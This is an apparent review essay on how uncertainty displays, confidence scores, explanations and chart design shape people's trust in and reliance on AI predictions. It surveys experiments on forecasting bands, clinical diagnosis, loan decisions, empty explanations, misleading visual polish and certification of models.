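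The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the questions, so the study can't show whether people relied less on forecasts that turned out to be wrong. It does show that uncertainty can be hard to act on. One participant asked what to do with it, while another said that uncertain absences would be a reason to plan for spare staff. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend replacing the band with something like colored risk categories or written warnings. They also cite a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues, in which people relied on the AI more appropriately when it expressed uncertainty as a frequency, as a dotplot does.

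The same 16 people also reviewed the AI's suggested changes to a schedule, with and without a short reason for each. They accepted an average of 4.50 of six suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without, and their confidence hardly changed. Eye tracking showed that the reasons drew attention away from the schedule, which people needed to check the advice. They spent 65 percent of their viewing time on the schedule with reasons and 73 percent without.

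### Uncertainty and trust

Showing uncertainty can also lower viewers' trust in a display. Srivastava, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps*, asked 161 people to rate maps of the United States on topics such as housing and crime. About half saw plain circles on each state, and the others saw circles whose edges were fuzzier where the data were less certain. The odds of a higher trust rating were 63 percent lower with the fuzzy circles. Trust fell further as more of the map became uncertain, but trust in maps with mostly low uncertainty didn't differ significantly from trust in the plain ones.

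People therefore responded to the amount of uncertainty as well as its presence, as good calibration requires. They also rated the maps as less accurate but not significantly less honest. However, the researchers had assigned the uncertainty levels artificially, and participants didn't have to decide whether any particular figure was right. The result also gives publishers who want people to trust a map a reason to leave the uncertainty out, even though doing so doesn't improve the data.

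Letting viewers control the display may restore some trust. Hu, Endert and Xiong (2026), in *Interaction Modulates Visual Interpretation and Trust in Uncertainty Visualizations*, showed people humidity forecasts for two cities, either as ranges or as several individual forecasts. Some viewers could choose how much of the uncertainty they saw, while others had a fixed display with the same information. Viewers with the controls trusted the display and its data more, but they were not significantly more confident in their own predictions. They also predicted a larger difference between the two cities. Hu and colleagues report no measure of accuracy, so the larger difference may have been more or less accurate.

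### A general shift or better selection

Like an explanation, a display of uncertainty can change how much of the AI's output people accept overall, or it can help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy had people predict others' incomes with an AI that displayed its confidence. People followed the AI more often when its confidence was high, but their decisions didn't improve. Poelitz and colleagues attribute this to a lack of complementary skills, since people also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence. Suppose the AI is right on half of those cases. Leaving them to a person who is also right on half gains nothing, while leaving them to someone who is right on 80 percent raises accuracy on those cases by 30 percentage points.

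A later study of 28 American clinicians appears to show that high confidence scores can be dangerous (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*). The clinicians diagnosed breast ultrasound images in sets of ten, first alone and then with an AI that was right about 81 percent of the time. They saw no confidence scores in the first set with AI advice, but did in later sets. The researchers counted 90 percent or more as high confidence.

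When the clinicians saw low scores, they trusted the AI significantly less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no score. According to the abstract, high scores substantially increased trust and led to overreliance. In the detailed results, however, high scores raised trust by only 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 5, which could be due to chance (p = 0.169).

The paper's evidence for overreliance is a drop in diagnostic accuracy, but the figures are inconsistent. It reports a significant drop of 1.5 percentage points with high confidence scores (p = 0.020) and a nonsignificant drop of 8.7 points with low scores (p = 0.675). The results for trust suggest that the two groups were about the same size, so the larger drop should have had the smaller p-value. The paper probably swapped either the two drops or the two p-values. If it swapped the drops, accuracy fell by 8.7 points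 with high scores, and overreliance is a serious concern. If it swapped the p-values, the significant drop occurred with low scores, perhaps because those images were harder, and is not evidence of overreliance. Counting how much wrong advice clinicians accepted at each confidence level would have measured overreliance more directly.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, provide such a count. They asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. Five of the six groups saw an AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83 percent, and four of those also got an explanation. The researchers chose the loans so that the AI was right on two of the four high-confidence predictions and three of the four low-confidence ones. Averaging their results for the individual loans gives these rates:

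| AI's confidence | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 87.9% | 79.2% | 8.7 |
| Low | 57.2% | 72.1% | −14.9 |

High confidence made people accept more predictions, both correct and incorrect. It also made the task feel easier, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. None of the explanations significantly changed the effect of confidence on reliance. Each rate is based on only one to three loans, so the differences between rows partly reflect the particular loans. But the result is roughly what we would expect when people follow a cue that doesn't distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones. Accepting every high-confidence prediction and rejecting every low-confidence one would have produced three good decisions out of eight, while accepting every prediction would have produced five.

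The scores were also hard to interpret. Low-confidence predictions had scores between 9 and 43 percent. These can't be the chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, because a model that gave its answer a 9 percent chance should have chosen the other one. Cau and Spano calculated the scores from a measure of model uncertainty and acknowledge that they weren't calibrated. Participants evidently still followed the scores, even though they had practiced on eight other loans with the same mix of confidence and correctness and had learned the right answer after each one.

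### Well-placed and badly placed warnings

Poelitz and colleagues' experiment with people separates the two effects most clearly, though it used written warnings instead of graphics. The 210 participants judged recorded moves in the puzzle, about 36 percent of which were right. One group saw only the AI's original message. A second also saw the puzzle board, and a third saw the message with a precise description of the piece the AI had chosen, which they could compare with the instruction. The last two groups saw the description and, on some moves, an expression of doubt. The researchers placed these doubts on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones for one group, and wherever the model's own uncertainty was high for the other.

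| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, doubts on known errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, doubts from the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message and board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

Marking known errors as doubtful helped people choose which moves to accept. They accepted far fewer wrong moves and only slightly fewer right ones, and did about as well as people who could see the board. Marking doubts based on the model's uncertainty mainly made people more suspicious. Compared with the description alone, acceptance fell by 18.5 percentage points for right moves and 6.9 for wrong ones, though these differences could be due to chance.

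The doubts were worded the same way in both groups, so the difference came from where they appeared. Placing them according to the model's uncertainty marked 42 moves, of which 29 were wrong. Marking 42 moves at random would have caught about 27 wrong ones. Perfect placement isn't possible in practice, because anyone who knew which moves were wrong could correct them.

Badly placed warnings do more harm when the AI is usually right. If it were right on 80 of 100 moves and people's acceptance rates stayed as they are in the table, people would make about 71 good decisions with the description alone, 72 with doubts on known errors and 58 with doubts based on the model's uncertainty. People would probably behave differently with a better AI, but developers should still check where the warnings appear before showing them to users.

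### Explaining limitations in advance

A developer can also warn people about a system once, before they use it. Ventura and colleagues tested this with 418 people in Britain, who rated an AI's assessments of 15 skin images. Beforehand, one group received only basic information, and three others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction.

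People who knew about this weakness trusted the individual predictions slightly more than people with the least information did (0.73 compared with 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1), and they estimated the AI's accuracy as higher. Whether their trust was better calibrated depended on which measure of the AI's performance the researchers compared it with. The two groups differed significantly on three of the six measures. The set of images a person saw explained an average of 31 percent of the variation in calibration, and the advance information added about 3 percent.

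A general warning, like a general shift in trust, applies to every image and doesn't show which predictions to doubt. The reliability score could have shown this, but all the groups saw it, so the experiment didn't test its effect. People's calibration also didn't improve over the 15 images. They never learned which lesions were really melanomas, so they couldn't tell whether a reliability score of 11 was a good reason to reject a prediction.

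## How a display can raise trust without good reason

Besides leaving out uncertainty, many other features of a display can raise trust without good reason, including some that can also help people judge a result. For example, a chart explaining a prediction may show a doctor that the pneumonia model subtracts points for asthma, or it may only reassure her that an explanation exists.

In *Beyond Trust Building*, Han and Schulz (2020) criticize earlier research on visual analytics for mostly trying to increase trust and largely ignoring misplaced trust. Calibrating trust sometimes requires lowering it. They suggest increasing trust by showing what the system does, explaining its results and letting users change its settings. To calibrate trust, they suggest showing uncertainty, previews of the result, and analysis steps that have worked on similar data before.

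The same feature can help users judge a system and also raise their trust without good reason. Han and Schulz recommend documenting where data came from so that users can judge it, but they add that such openness can lead users to think the makers have nothing to hide, which raises trust in general. A doctor may therefore trust a model more because of a long list of sources that she hasn't read. To find out which effect a feature has, researchers need to test it on a good system and a bad one. If trust rises equally for both, the feature has raised trust without helping users tell the good system from the bad one.

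### Trust junk

*Trust Junk and Evil Knobs* (Wall, Matzen and colleagues, 2024) collects claims about which design choices raise trust. Two researchers searched abstracts of visualization and human-computer interaction papers from 2019 to 2022, found 55 papers, and added 10 from their reference lists. After screening, they drew nine claims from 40 papers. Wall and colleagues compare each design choice to a knob because it can help at one setting and mislead at another.

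| People are said to trust a system more if | How this can help them | How it can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| The model is accurate | They know what performance to expect | They overlook errors because they heard that accuracy is high |
| It explains itself | They understand its results | The detail overwhelms them, or the explanation is false |
| It shows uncertainty | They know the limits of a result | They misread the uncertainty or ignore it |
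| It shows where data and results came from | They can retrace the analysis | A respected logo takes the place of evidence |
| Its charts show fine detail | They see outliers and subtle differences | Too many lines hide what matters |
| It offers several views | They can compare them | The number of panels makes the analysis look complete |
| It is attractive and easy to use | They work faster | Polish hides faults |
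| It is interactive | They can test their ideas about the model | The controls give them an illusion of control |
| Colleagues or a friendly virtual agent recommend it | They adopt a good tool | They follow the recommendation without looking at the evidence |

Wall and colleagues use the term "trust junk" for anything that raises trust but has no meaningful connection to the model or data. One example is a control that does nothing, like the button at some pedestrian crossings. Developers can also deliberately make explanations that misrepresent a model.

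The nine claims don't show how often each feature raises trust, because the reviewers kept only papers that reported an effect. Some claims have exceptions. Fuzzy circles made people trust maps less, and in Honeycutt and colleagues' first study, people who corrected a face detector's boxes trusted the detector less.

### Explanations that carry no information

In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let somebody go ahead of them. When the request was small, five pages, 60 percent agreed without being given a reason, and 94 percent agreed when told that the person was in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new, 93 percent agreed.

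In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested how empty explanations affect trust in a diet app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. A second saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third was told that the app calculated calories and nutritional values from the mother's details, and saw how certain the app was.

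| Of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The groups were too small for statistical tests, and the choice of lunch wasn't very important. The supposedly empty explanation for lunch also had some content, since it promised the best result from the recommended meal. All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise may have persuaded them more than the fact that the explanation was worded like a reason.

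A larger experiment shows that satisfaction ratings can fail to distinguish an empty explanation from a useful one. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) gave online workers chess puzzles with advice from a computer. After a wrong move, some workers saw only the recommended move. Others also read either an empty reason ("This move is the most advantageous") or a useful one ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). The workers then solved new puzzles without help.

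The 96 people who answered the survey were about equally satisfied in all three groups, and they rated the empty and useful reasons as about equally good explanations. But on the new puzzles, people who had read useful reasons scored significantly higher on average (0.129) than people who had read empty ones (0.102). Two moves in 30 seconds would score 0.129, and two moves in 49 seconds would score 0.101. During practice, the group with empty reasons had scored slightly higher than the group with useful ones.

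Shymanski and colleagues predicted that any coherent explanation would satisfy people more than no explanation, but their data don't support this. Each explanation briefly blurred the rest of the screen, which may have annoyed people and made them less satisfied. The test scores leave out 44 percent of attempts, mainly unfinished, very slow or error-filled ones, so they describe the more serious attempts.

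In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human readers. In one experiment, the models estimated the error in a forecast of a household's electricity use. They chose the right error range 41.7 percent of the time when given feature attributions and accuracy figures, and 39.2 percent when also given a fluent written explanation, but the difference wasn't significant. In another experiment, an explanation written for a different forecast raised the models' confidence about as much as the correct one did. When the inputs were abnormal, explanations made the models worse at flagging unreliable forecasts. Human readers may react differently, but researchers could easily repeat the test with people.

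An explanation that people find implausible can lower trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none. The result may differ because people have their own opinions about songs and could disagree with the reasons, whereas an explanation such as "necessary for the algorithm" gives them nothing to disagree with.

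### Attractive and simple charts

In *Fooled by beautiful data*, Lin and Thornton (2021) collected graphs from social media, news reports and scientific publications, and found in three studies that the more beautiful a graph was, the more people trusted it. This could be sensible if careful researchers also make better-looking graphs, so a fourth study varied both how beautiful and how misleading the graphs were. Trust depended on how beautiful a graph was, but not on how misleading it was.

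More recent research suggests that people also use a chart's appearance to guess who made it. MIT's *Charts can be social artifacts that communicate more than just data* describes a 2025 project on how people read charts on social media. According to Holistic News' *Your Brain Believes the Look, Not the Data*, the researchers showed people charts with the title, text and axis labels removed. People still gave detailed guesses about where the charts came from, such as a corporate presentation or a "conservative boomer". By the same reasoning, a risk score styled like a medical journal might seem to come from doctors. However, nobody in the project had to decide whether to accept an AI's result.

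People can also trust simple charts more than they should. Wall and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, rated how much they trusted each chart, and predicted the trend for the next two weeks. Participants most trusted charts with a single line and no uncertainty, or with a single 95 percent band, and these charts led to the worst predictions. When the researchers relabeled the same band as 25, 50 or 99 percent, trust didn't change in proportion, although a 25 percent band should miss the true number three times out of four.

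The largest group of participants, 39.5 percent, said they trusted charts with several forecasts more than the simplest chart. One participant suspected that a chart with few lines reflected too little research. With six to nine forecasts, people had fairly high trust and made good predictions. Showing more than nine made the charts harder to use without improving trust or predictions.

People may trust the band partly because it is familiar. Wall and colleagues report that people often trust a familiar chart more than an unfamiliar one that shows more of the data. Some of this trust is reasonable, since people are less likely to misread a chart they know. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants found too much text or too many numbers tiring and confusing, and wanted short reasons they could act on. But the study relied on participants'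 own ratings of trust, so it can't show whether short reasons would help them spot errors.

### The feeling of having understood

Eight of the ten people who saw empty explanations in the diet app felt that they understood how it processed the data, although they had learned almost nothing about it. This feeling may raise trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people explanation charts from seven decision scenarios, with and without text written by a language model. With the text, people's ratings of their own understanding rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust rose by 0.26. The gains were largest among people who knew least about such charts.

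A statistical analysis suggested that the text raised trust partly by making people feel that they understood more. But Truss and colleagues didn't vary that feeling separately from the text, and they didn't test what people had actually understood. The text may have helped people read the charts correctly, or it may have raised trust without informing them, like the diet app's empty reasons. To find out, researchers could add a third condition with equally fluent text about a different chart, and ask all participants what the model would do if an input changed.

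*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that explanations given as rules, pictures or ordinary language all raised overall trust scores. If such different formats all raise trust, it may depend more on having an explanation than on what people learn from it.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) provides some evidence that an explanation's content matters too. The study measured how much people relied on an AI instead of asking whether they trusted it. People relied on the AI more when it gave a range of input values that would change its result than when it gave no explanation. A single value had no significant effect, and the effect of the range disappeared when the researchers hid important inputs. If the mere presence of a reason had caused the effect, hiding the inputs should have mattered less. But people who rely on an AI more may also accept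 more wrong results.

### Testing trust in a better and a worse model

*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing calibration, because participants rated both a better and a worse model for recognizing handwritten digits. A visualization called Unsupervised DeepView showed each digit as a dot on a map, with light areas where the model was uncertain and dark areas where it was certain. Examples of digits that the model had marked as certain or uncertain appeared beside the map.

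The 100 people who saw the maps knew that both models had the same accuracy figures. The researchers had trained one model without regularization, a technique that helps a model handle new cases, and its map showed far more uncertainty. On a scale from 1 (most trust) to 6, people gave that model an average of 3.51 and the better one 2.91, a significant difference, so they could use the visualization to tell the models apart.

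However, many of them seem to have used a simple rule. Of the 85 people who explained their choice, 36 said they had looked at the number of certain or uncertain points, and 29 had looked at whether the labels on individual digits made sense. The rule worked here because the worse model also had more uncertain points. Here is an invented case in which it fails:

| Model | Errors in 1,000 digits | Digits marked uncertain | Errors among the marked digits |
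|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 100 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 10 | 2 |

Someone who checks every marked digit finds 40 errors with model A and only 2 with model B. But someone who trusts the model with fewer uncertain points will choose B. A better test would include a pair of models like these.

Newen and colleagues also compared the visualization with plain accuracy figures, which another 96 people used. The two groups didn't differ significantly in their satisfaction with the explanation or in their trust. Newen and colleagues report that the visualization did significantly worse on mistrust, but the p-value of 0.070 is above their own threshold of 0.05. Accuracy figures also helped people distinguish between models. In an earlier task, all 196 participants compared two models using their accuracy figures on two sets of images. One model scored 99 and 80 percent, and the other scored 95 and 90. Participants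 trusted the more consistent model more by 0.58 points, almost the same as the 0.60-point difference between the two maps.

### What explanations do to clinicians' trust

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) screened 778 articles for *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* and found ten studies that measured how explanations affected practicing clinicians' trust. Explanations raised trust in five studies and could raise or lower it in two, depending on factors such as the form of the explanation. Two studies found no effect, and one reached no clear conclusion. These counts are only a rough guide, because one study had two physicians and all ten had at least a moderate risk of bias.

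Of the ten studies, eight used surveys, including two that also used interviews, and two used only interviews. They therefore mostly measured attitudes, and none tried to determine how much trust was appropriate. Measuring attitudes alone can miss both the benefits and the harms of an explanation. In one study of 223 physicians, marks on X-rays helped those who weren't radiologists make more accurate diagnoses but had little or no effect on trust. In another, 41 physicians and pharmacists accepted an AI's recommendations more readily when they came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify which recommendations were wrong.

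In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people who looked for brief awakenings in sleep recordings rated their trust in an AI at 7.3 without explanations and 8.8 with them. With explanations, they trusted the AI more than their own scoring, which they rated at 8.4. The researchers could find strong signs that one participant's trust was misplaced only because they also measured how well participants did the task.

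Zana Buçinca and colleagues, including Gajos and Glassman, found in 2020 that easier measurements could not replace tests of real decisions. People's skill at predicting an AI's output from its explanation didn't predict how well they made decisions with it, and neither did their ratings of trust and preference.

### Whether to move beyond explanation

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) conclude that researchers should stop trying to earn users' trust by adding explanations to complex models. They make exceptions for models that people can read directly and for tools that help developers find bugs. They argue that a faithful explanation of a large neural network is too complicated for most users, while a simple one omits so much that it gives them a false sense of understanding. In medicine, even a faithful explanation describes the model rather than the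 patient.

One proposal is for qualified experts to check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify it if it does well. Users could then rely on it as patients rely on acetaminophen, a painkiller that clinical trials have shown to work although scientists don't fully understand how.

The experiments on empty explanations support the critics' warning that people can feel informed without learning anything. But the *JAMA* experiment they cite, in which a biased AI with heatmaps made clinicians less accurate, is weaker evidence than it looks. Accuracy fell about as much without the heatmaps, so the heatmaps didn't cause the drop, though they didn't prevent it either. Treating explanations as either complete or misleading also leaves out small, exact answers, such as the result of a what-if probe.

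Certification can miss faults too. The real pneumonia models would probably have passed a test against the hospital's own records despite the asthma problem. The researchers noticed that problem only in the readable rules. This supports the critics' exception for readable models, but it also shows that testing predictions isn't enough if the test data come from patients who received different care.

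Researchers who defend explanations argue that good ones help people check a result. In *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues describe three studies of a mushroom-picking app. The app showed the likely species in a photo and whether the mushroom was edible, but it was sometimes wrong. Some people also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and the most similar training photo for each suggested species. Among 410 people online, those who saw these explanations made significantly more correct decisions about which mushrooms to pick. General information about how the AI worked had no significant effect.

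The researchers repeated the experiment with 328 visitors to an artificial forest at an art festival. The explanations again improved decisions, but some of the earlier results for self-reported trust didn't recur. In a third study with 501 people, who each saw at most one kind of explanation, similar photos helped most. If the app identifies a pictured mushroom as a parasol but shows a parasol that looks different, the user has a reason to leave the pictured mushroom alone.

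This is good evidence that a display can improve decisions by showing people something they can compare with the case in front of them. It is less certain how much similar photos would help in a real forest. The researchers deliberately included some suspicious-looking explanations in the third study, and similar photos seemed to help most when such an explanation came with a wrong prediction. A photo that makes a death cap look like a parasol could lead to worse decisions.

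Other studies support showing the raw evidence. In Poelitz and colleagues' experiment, people who could see the puzzle board accepted far fewer of the AI's wrong moves. But the evidence helps only if people look at it. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of AI answers based on retrieved documents, reports that trust didn't always match the quality of the answers, and that some people ignored explanations because they felt they already knew the topic.

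The evidence for showing provenance and past errors is weaker. Han and Schulz recommend showing provenance, but their position paper reports no experiment. When Rollwagen and colleagues showed ward staff how last month's forecasts had turned out, the staff were no better at finding the days that needed action. A list of past errors might help more if it showed errors in cases similar to the current one, such as other patients with asthma when the current patient has asthma.

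Certification and displays that support checking can catch different errors, so a hospital could use both. Specialists could test the pneumonia model before anyone used it, including on asthmatics who had received ordinary care. Doctors could then follow a link from the minus 4 to the patient records behind it when a score looked odd. The specialists would be more likely to find a fault that affects hundreds of patients, while a doctor might notice that her patient is unlike anyone in the test.
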